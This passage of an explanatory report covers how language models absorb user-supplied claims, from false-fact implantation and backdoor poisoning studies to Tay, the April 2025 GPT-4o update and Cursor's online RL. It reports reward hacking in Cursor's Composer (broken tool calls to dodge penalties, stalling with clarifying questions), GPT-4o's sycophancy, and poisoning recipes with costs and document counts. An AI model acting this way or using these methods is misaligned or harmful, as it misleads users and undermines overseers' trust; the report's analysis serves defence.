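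Both remedies protect old knowledge but don't reject false claims. Sun and colleagues counted learning the new text as a success, even when they had designed the text to be false. If someone planted the 20 mg limit, these methods would help the model learn it without contaminating its answers about other drugs.

### New facts and invented answers

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than ones that fitted its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate, or state something false as if it knew it, rose linearly. The paper concludes that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use that knowledge better.

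A developer could stop the training early. Since the model learns the new facts last, this should avoid much of the harm, but the model would also miss most of the new facts. That may be acceptable when the purpose is to teach a style of answering. It doesn't help a hospital that wants the model to learn a new dose.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings that suggest how the harm arises. First, fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses they had learned for unfamiliar training examples. A model trained to state exact doses for unfamiliar drugs might then state exact doses for other unfamiliar drugs. Second, the answer to a new fact becomes more likely in unrelated contexts, which is the spread that Sun and colleagues measured. The paper also notes that most earlier experiments mixed several types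 of knowledge in the training data, which makes it hard to tell which type causes the problem.

### How deeply a model holds a trained-in falsehood

Priming shows how a claim affects other answers, but not whether the model treats the claim as true when it matters. *Believe It or Not*, which found that the apparent credibility of sources made almost no difference to learning, also tested how deeply models believed the false facts.

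The researchers compared three ways of giving false facts to Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They put a persuasive statement in the prompt, edited the weights with AlphaEdit, or trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, as described earlier. They used 24 facts of four kinds:

| Kind of false claim | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held firmly |
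| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Held firmly |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held, but with detectable traces inside the network |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge |

The first test was generality, or whether a model used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it. After learning that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents and models given the fact in their prompt used the false fact in such tasks, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

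In the tests of fact editing, a new fact didn't change the answers that followed from it. Training on documents can change those answers, and it works better when the documents vary. When the researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of one description, it answered direct questions about the fact as well as a model trained on varied documents, but used the fact much less in indirect tasks. To make the 20 mg limit affect the advice on a ward's treatment plan, a developer might therefore need thousands of documents that discuss the limit in different settings. An attacker could generate them with a language model for about $80 per fact at the prices the researchers paid for their main model, or $16 with a cheaper one.

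The second test was robustness. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent with supporting details from the invented documents. In tests with a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning also had almost no effect on its answers, and it changed sides partway through in at most about 10% of cases.

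For the third test, the researchers trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones and applied them to the new facts. Except for the most absurd facts, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. In a stricter version, they searched for any direction in the network's activity that separated false implanted facts from true statements, including true facts implanted in the same way. This probe detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where it succeeded, the model may not have represented the claim as false, because the probe could have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent use of words for surprise.

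### Which claims fail to take hold

Claims that contradicted basic science or history failed most often, but some failed only on certain tests. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted much of the variation in success, with an r² of about 0.6 on most measures.

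The weights somewhat resist false information, depending on how badly it conflicts with what the model already knows. A claim that a dose limit has been halved is unlikely to meet much resistance. Regulators do cut doses, and an announcement from last month, whether real or forged, resembles events from after the training data ends, which the models accepted most completely.

Labelling the documents as false gave little protection. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. Both notices weakened the models' belief in only the most absurd claims. When asked directly, the models recognised that documents with these notices were false, but training still made them accept the plausible claims. A developer who trains on users' remarks with the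 word "unchecked" in front of each one shouldn't expect the label to do much to stop the model from believing false remarks.

One change did prevent the model from accepting a false fact. The researchers trained it on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend the fact was true. Without that prompt, the model no longer accepted the fact. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role rather than how it answers truthfully. The same instruction worked less well at the top of ordinary documents.

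The documents also caused a form of priming. One false fact was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous support from the regulator's advisers. A model trained on this could mention Relyvrio when asked how the US regulator assesses drugs for rare diseases, or even what to consider when choosing a career in health policy. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages reduced these mentions. Starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker and excluding the marker from the loss reduced them further, because the model learned to mention the subject mainly when the marker was present. The models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training, and they accepted the false facts about as firmly as without these measures.

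It usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a false fact, whereas Sun and colleagues found priming after three presentations of one text. The two experiments used different models, training methods and measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a few updates from a user's remark could disturb related answers long before the model has learned the new fact coherently.

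### Updating only a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning, which reduced the loss of general knowledge from 89% to 11% in the earlier comparison, is designed to limit the damage by updating only selected weights. Lin and colleagues replaced one feed-forward layer in the middle of their model with a memory of a million slots. For each token, each of the memory layer's four heads reads 32 slots. One batch can use thousands of slots, some of which help with grammar or other general tasks, so training them all would still damage the model.

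To choose slots, they borrowed TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words that are common in one document but rare in others. The score of slot i is

[c(i) / Σ_j c(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (n_i + 1)]

Here c(i) is how often the new batch uses the slot, N is the number of background batches, and n_i is how many of those use the slot. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches of general web text. Suppose a slot accounts for 1% of the new batch's reads, but all 1,000 background batches also use it. Its score is 0.01 × log 1, which is zero. If another slot accounts for 0.4% of the reads and nine background batches use it, its score is 0.004 × log 100.1, or about 0.018. The system updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else in the model.

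The method protects knowledge only if the model uses it to process the background text. When Lin and colleagues left out the background text and ranked slots only by their use in the new batch, the model learned equally well but forgot more. It also forgot more when they replaced the web text with the questions they were teaching.

The figures for full fine-tuning (89%) and LoRA (71%) depend partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Lin and colleagues gave each method the optimiser that suited it best, and sparse memory's was simpler. With that simpler optimiser, one LoRA run lost only about a third of its score on the old questions, but it reached just 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for sparse memory. Sparse memory also forgot less when all the methods used the same, more complex optimiser, so its advantage seems real.

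*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that had already finished pretraining. The models learned little from full fine-tuning and became much worse at mathematics problems, but with sparse updates they learned quickly and forgot very little. The paper also tested another way to score memory slots, based on KL divergence, which preserved more old knowledge when the new data gave only a weak signal.

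None of these scores depends on whether the new statement is true. The model probably uses the slots that store the drug's 40 mg limit when reading about the drug, but seldom for general web text, so the rule would overwrite them. This protects the model's knowledge of other subjects but not the disputed fact. The model might also lose the limit for a rare drug with a similar name if that drug shares those slots and hardly appears in the background text.

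Updates of this kind should be easier to undo. The 500 slots contain about half a million numbers, so an operator could save the old values before each update and restore them if a claim turned out to be false. This would work cleanly only until another update changed the same slots.

### Learning from a copy that has read the document

Self-distillation limits damage by changing what the model is trained to reproduce. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains a question, an expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own way. The student receives only the question and generates a response. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's.

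Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the method trains the student on text it wrote itself, so the student corrects its own mistakes instead of copying sentences it would not have written. It also uses a teacher that tends to make only the changes the expert's answer justifies. In a test of choosing software tools, the original model solved 42% of problems, while the teacher solved all of them after seeing the right answer to each. The teacher's outputs were also closer to the original model's than those of a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers (KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26). Earlier research had found that models forget less when training keeps them close to their original outputs.

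Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in a row. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost each skill once it started learning the next, but with self-distillation it kept them. They also tested new facts, using questions about Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. For both skills and facts, they report better learning and much less forgetting with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning.

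Unlike the methods above, self-distillation can also limit how far a doubtful claim moves the model. Suppose a model gives the 20 mg limit a probability of 0.1%, and raises this to 0.9% when it reads an ordinary user's report, in line with the earlier Bayesian calculation. Training on the report's text would keep pushing the probability towards 100%, whereas a student that learns from a fixed teacher would stop at 0.9%, however many training steps it took.

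This limit could fail in practice. Shenfeld and colleagues normally let the teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's, rather than keeping them fixed. If the teacher then rereads the same report, it starts from a higher probability and raises it again. In the toy example, four complete rounds would bring the probability to 87%, as if four independent users had made the same report. The method also relies on the model judging the report well in context, but in the tests described earlier, models hardly distinguished between reliable and unreliable news sites. The teacher's prompt presents the expert's answer as an example to learn from, which does little to encourage scepticism.

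Self-distillation therefore protects old knowledge and could keep the model from learning some false claims, but only those it already treats as unlikely when they are in its context. A developer could make better use of this by keeping the teacher's weights fixed and adding each claim's source and date to the teacher's context. Training the model to copy a teacher that has the claim in context might also reduce priming, since Sun and colleagues found less priming from text in context than from training on it.

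### Training on the user's question

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, update a model during use without any correct answers. Their method, TLM, trains the model to predict the questions it receives. The quantity it lowers is perplexity:

P(x) = exp[−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})]

where x is a text of T tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens.

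Learning to predict a question can help a model predict the answer if the gradients for the two agree, as with the definitions and questions that Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied. Hu and colleagues found compatible gradients in 98.75% of 400 batches, but their data paired real questions with suitable answers. If a user writes "now that the limit is 20 mg, how many tablets can I take?", learning to predict the question could just as easily make the model more likely to give an answer that fits a false premise.

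TLM deliberately favours surprising text. It skips any question with a perplexity below about 20, and gives the others a weight of

S(x) = 0.1 × P(x)/20

A perplexity of 40 gives a weight of 0.2, and a perplexity of 200 gives a weight of 1. The method then multiplies this weight by the perplexity, so the raw gradient grows even faster, although the optimiser evens out some of the difference. Hu and colleagues give more weight to surprising questions because they found that models learned more from them and that training on very predictable questions could do harm.

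This selection accounts for little of the benefit. On medical questions, lowering the perplexity raised the score of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights from 0.127 to 0.233, and adding selection raised it to 0.237. The score measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so part of the gain could come from learning how medical answers are usually worded. Selection saved more computation when the model updated itself as questions came in, reducing training passes by about 70%.

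To limit forgetting, TLM changes only a LoRA adapter. On mathematics problems, this preserved more of the model's earlier ability than updating all the weights did, but training with LoRA still caused a lot of forgetting in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

TLM has no test for false information, and its preference for surprising text doesn't reliably select false claims either. Perplexity is an average over the whole text, so one unexpected number has little effect on it. Suppose a user's message has 50 tokens, 49 of which the model predicts with a probability of 1 in 10, while "20" has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The message's perplexity is about 11, so TLM would skip it. If a nurse wrote the same claim in unfamiliar abbreviations, its perplexity might be 60, and TLM would train on it. A message of scrambled words could get more weight than either message.

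## What happened when deployed systems learned from their users

Companies that update a model's weights from everyday use have mostly trained it on how users react to its answers, not on the facts that users state. They usually keep those facts in a separate memory for each user, where a false one mainly affects that user, while a bad change to the weights can affect everyone.

### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter, expecting it to improve by talking to large numbers of people. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built filters, run studies with varied groups of users and tested Tay under many conditions. It also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot that about 40 million people used in China. Within 24 hours, a coordinated group exploited a weakness the company had missed, and Tay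 posted offensive words and images. Microsoft took it offline.

eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and went on to write offensive posts of its own. Microsoft didn't explain the weakness or how Tay learned, so the case is poor evidence about changes to weights. A chatbot can repeat an insult from its current conversation without having learned anything. Tay is better evidence that filters and user studies can miss what an organised group will try.

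### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, went wrong without any attack. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in one stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts. Several reward signals score each response, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

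The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that users' votes probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

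A toy example shows how a small change in the weighting can have this effect. Suppose a user insists that the drug's limit is now 20 mg, and the model can either suggest checking the label or simply agree. The older signals score the careful answer 0.8 and the agreeable one 0.5, while users' votes score them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of users' votes | Careful answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
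| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

At 30%, training still favours the careful answer, but at 50% it favours agreement. The model has then become more likely to accept whatever the next user tells it, without having learned anything about the drug.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so this one probably shared the bias of the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

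OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it still had the old weights, but restoring them also removed whatever the update had improved.

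OpenAI then decided to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if users in a trial liked the model. It promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should help when users eventually regret following bad advice, but it helps less with factual errors, because a user who never discovers that an answer was wrong can stay satisfied with it.

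OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of these changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the votes.

### How Cursor trains on its users' actions

Cursor, a code editor, updates its models from use much more often. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to train Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

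In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions.

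The training method needs data from the current version of the model, because each new version makes different suggestions. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before it can calculate the next update. In 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million in that time, although many wouldn't lead to a suggestion.

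The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Most of the improvement seems to have come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) described a similar process for Composer, a Cursor model that carries out longer programming tasks. In each cycle, Cursor pools billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Before releasing the new version, Cursor runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that the model hasn't become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

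In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but they reflect what users did with the code, which is more informative than a vote. Programmers who accept faulty code may find out within minutes, when the program fails, but a nurse who accepts a wrong dose limit from a chatbot gets no such signal.

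### What pooling corrects

Pooling data from many users reduces random error. Suppose users accept 25% of one version's suggestions and would accept 26% of the next version's. With 1,000 suggestions from each version, the measured difference has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the improvement. With a million from each, the standard error is 0.06 points. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer's training signal was noisy enough that training needed large batches.

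Pooling doesn't remove an error that affects all the data in the same way. Composer's training had two such errors. One arose because Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had incorrectly called a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose it would succeed at a task 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for a real attempt would be 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, but a broken call would be discarded and avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

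In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Nothing in the reward discouraged this, so without a correction it would have made fewer and fewer edits. The company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. More data wouldn't have solved either problem, since each new batch contained the same incentive.

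Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in real use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. This is plausible for programming, but many people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it. Users can correct a model only when they notice a problem and it bothers them.

Coordinated users can also have far more influence on one subject than their share of all the data suggests, because votes on other subjects do little to offset theirs. An organised group that casts 1,000 of a million votes casts only 0.1% of the total. But if all 1,000 are about one rare drug that ordinary users vote on just 50 times, the group casts 95% of the votes about that drug.

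### How few documents can corrupt a model

In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest study of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* notes that models learn from large amounts of public internet text, so almost anyone can write something that ends up in their training data.

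The study tested a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular phrase. The researchers added documents that taught models to produce gibberish after the phrase and to behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. The backdoor didn't work reliably in any model with 100 malicious documents, but it worked at every size with 250. Those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

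Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples however large the training set is. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The number also stayed nearly constant in smaller experiments with fine-tuning, so the result matters for systems that continue to train on users' data.

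The backdoor phrase hardly appears anywhere else, so the malicious documents provide almost all the evidence about what follows it, however much other text the model reads. This may be why the number of documents needed stayed nearly constant. By contrast, a planted claim that a drug's dose limit is 20 mg would have to compete with thousands of pages that give 40 mg. In the earlier pretraining example, the model's answer followed the share of documents that gave each number in the same context. In the experiments that trained models to believe false facts, researchers usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

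Anthropic also warns that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier research found harder to implant. It argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting text into the training data, not the number of documents they need. A product that trains on its users' votes removes much of that difficulty, because anyone with an account can contribute.

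### False knowledge through user feedback

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could use feedback to teach a model something false. The simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on the answers, but couldn't write the answers or alter the training. The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, and 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% of them malicious.

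| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in multiple-choice questions | Appeared in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A false description of an invented animal | 65% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the false description of the animal 5% of the time and the false financial news 34% of the time. Its score on a general test hardly changed, so an operator who checked only general ability would probably have missed the attack.

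The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this happened because the malicious examples all shifted the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concerned other matters and didn't counteract them.

The attack looks much less powerful in the open-ended tests, where the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 malicious examples, the model still returned to what it had learned before. With 5,000, half of all the data, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The attack also had much less effect with another common training method. Hillel and colleagues report figures of only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers, though they call the effects comparable.

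Feedback was better at promoting what the model could already do, such as writing insecure code, than at replacing what it knew. The GPT-4o update fits this pattern, since agreeing with users was nothing new for the model. For the drug, malicious votes might therefore make a model more likely to accept "20 mg" when a user suggests it, without making it give that figure unprompted. But models with 7 billion weights are small, and companies may have safeguards the experiments didn't include.

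### How ChatGPT and Claude remember what users say

The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude are everyday examples of the first view, although they store less about each claim than the records described earlier do.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page current in October 2026, describes two versions of the feature. The older one keeps a list of separate memories, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary and can also draw on past chats, files and connected services such as Gmail. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes roughly the opposite change. Claude used to combine a user's chats into a summary every 24 hours, but now saves individual topics during the conversation.

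| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A summary or a list of saved memories | Separate topics |
| Merging | The newer version continually revises the summary | New details go into topics as the user chats |
| Correction | The user can tell ChatGPT or edit the memory | The user can tell Claude or edit the topic |
| Link to the source | Some answers list the chats, files or emails behind them | Citations link to past chats |
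| Deleting the original chat | Doesn't delete a separate saved memory | Doesn't delete the related memory |

To remove a statement from ChatGPT completely, a user may need to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any files or connected sources that contain it. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to use the information and doesn't delete its source. In Claude's older system, the summary changed when a user deleted a chat. Now a topic can remain in memory after the chat it came from is deleted. This lets users tidy up old chats without losing the topic, but makes it harder to trace where the information came from. If the nurse deletes the chat in which she misread a memo, the false limit can remain without the text that would reveal the mistake.

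Stored memories also need updating as time passes. OpenAI's example is a note that someone is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is out of date by Sunday. Since 2025, ChatGPT has used a background process called "dreaming" to select useful information from past chats. The training stage in the Sleep method and Anthropic's review of notes have the same name, but OpenAI's process updates stored memory. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports OpenAI's own test results for the 2025 and 2026 versions. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%.

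Like LongMemEval, these tests measure whether ChatGPT remembers and applies what it was told, not whether it was true. Neither company's help page describes checking whether a remembered statement is true or scoring the credibility of its source. Such checks matter little for a user's name or taste in food, which the user knows best, but they matter more when a nurse states a regulator's dose limit, because the nurse isn't the final authority on it.

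The companies do restrict some subjects. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive information such as a user's health or religion. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that Claude never stores government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user turns on memory for sensitive topics. These rules protect privacy, so they exclude information because of its subject, not because it is unreliable.

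### Claims kept for one user and claims that reach everyone

The four situations behind the drug claim have different consequences in a personal memory and in shared weights:

| | In one user's memory | In everyone's model |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator changed the limit | Right for this user, but others still get the old limit | Right for everyone |
| The user is mistaken | The user may keep hearing the mistake repeated | Probably little effect, unless others make the same mistake |
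| The rule applies to one hospital | Useful at work, but possibly misleading elsewhere | Wrong for most users |
| Someone planted the claim | Mostly confined to the attacker's account | Could harm anyone who asks |

A personal memory therefore limits the damage, but it has its own weaknesses. The mistaken nurse might tell ChatGPT about the 20 mg limit in October, hear it repeated in November and take this as confirmation, although ChatGPT is only repeating what she said. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that it does so in general. Connected services can also expose personal memory to claims from other people, such as those in a user's email.

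Projects offer something between personal and shared memory. Each Claude project has its own memory, and ChatGPT can restrict memory to a single project. A nurse could keep the hospital's rule in a work project, so it wouldn't affect her questions about a relative's prescription. But both companies limit these features in medical settings. Claude's memory isn't available to organisations whose agreements cover HIPAA, the US health privacy law. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer form of memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells users not to enter protected health information when using it.

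If the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on in a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI may also use the user's chats and remembered information to improve its models. ChatGPT could then save a remark to memory straight away, and the same remark could contribute to a shared model months later. Deleting the memory would stop ChatGPT from using it in future conversations, but wouldn't undo earlier training.

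By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on content from business, education or healthcare workspaces. This protects confidential information, but it also excludes corrections from some of the people best placed to report a real change in a drug's limit, such as hospital pharmacists. OpenAI may still train on anonymous remarks from personal accounts.
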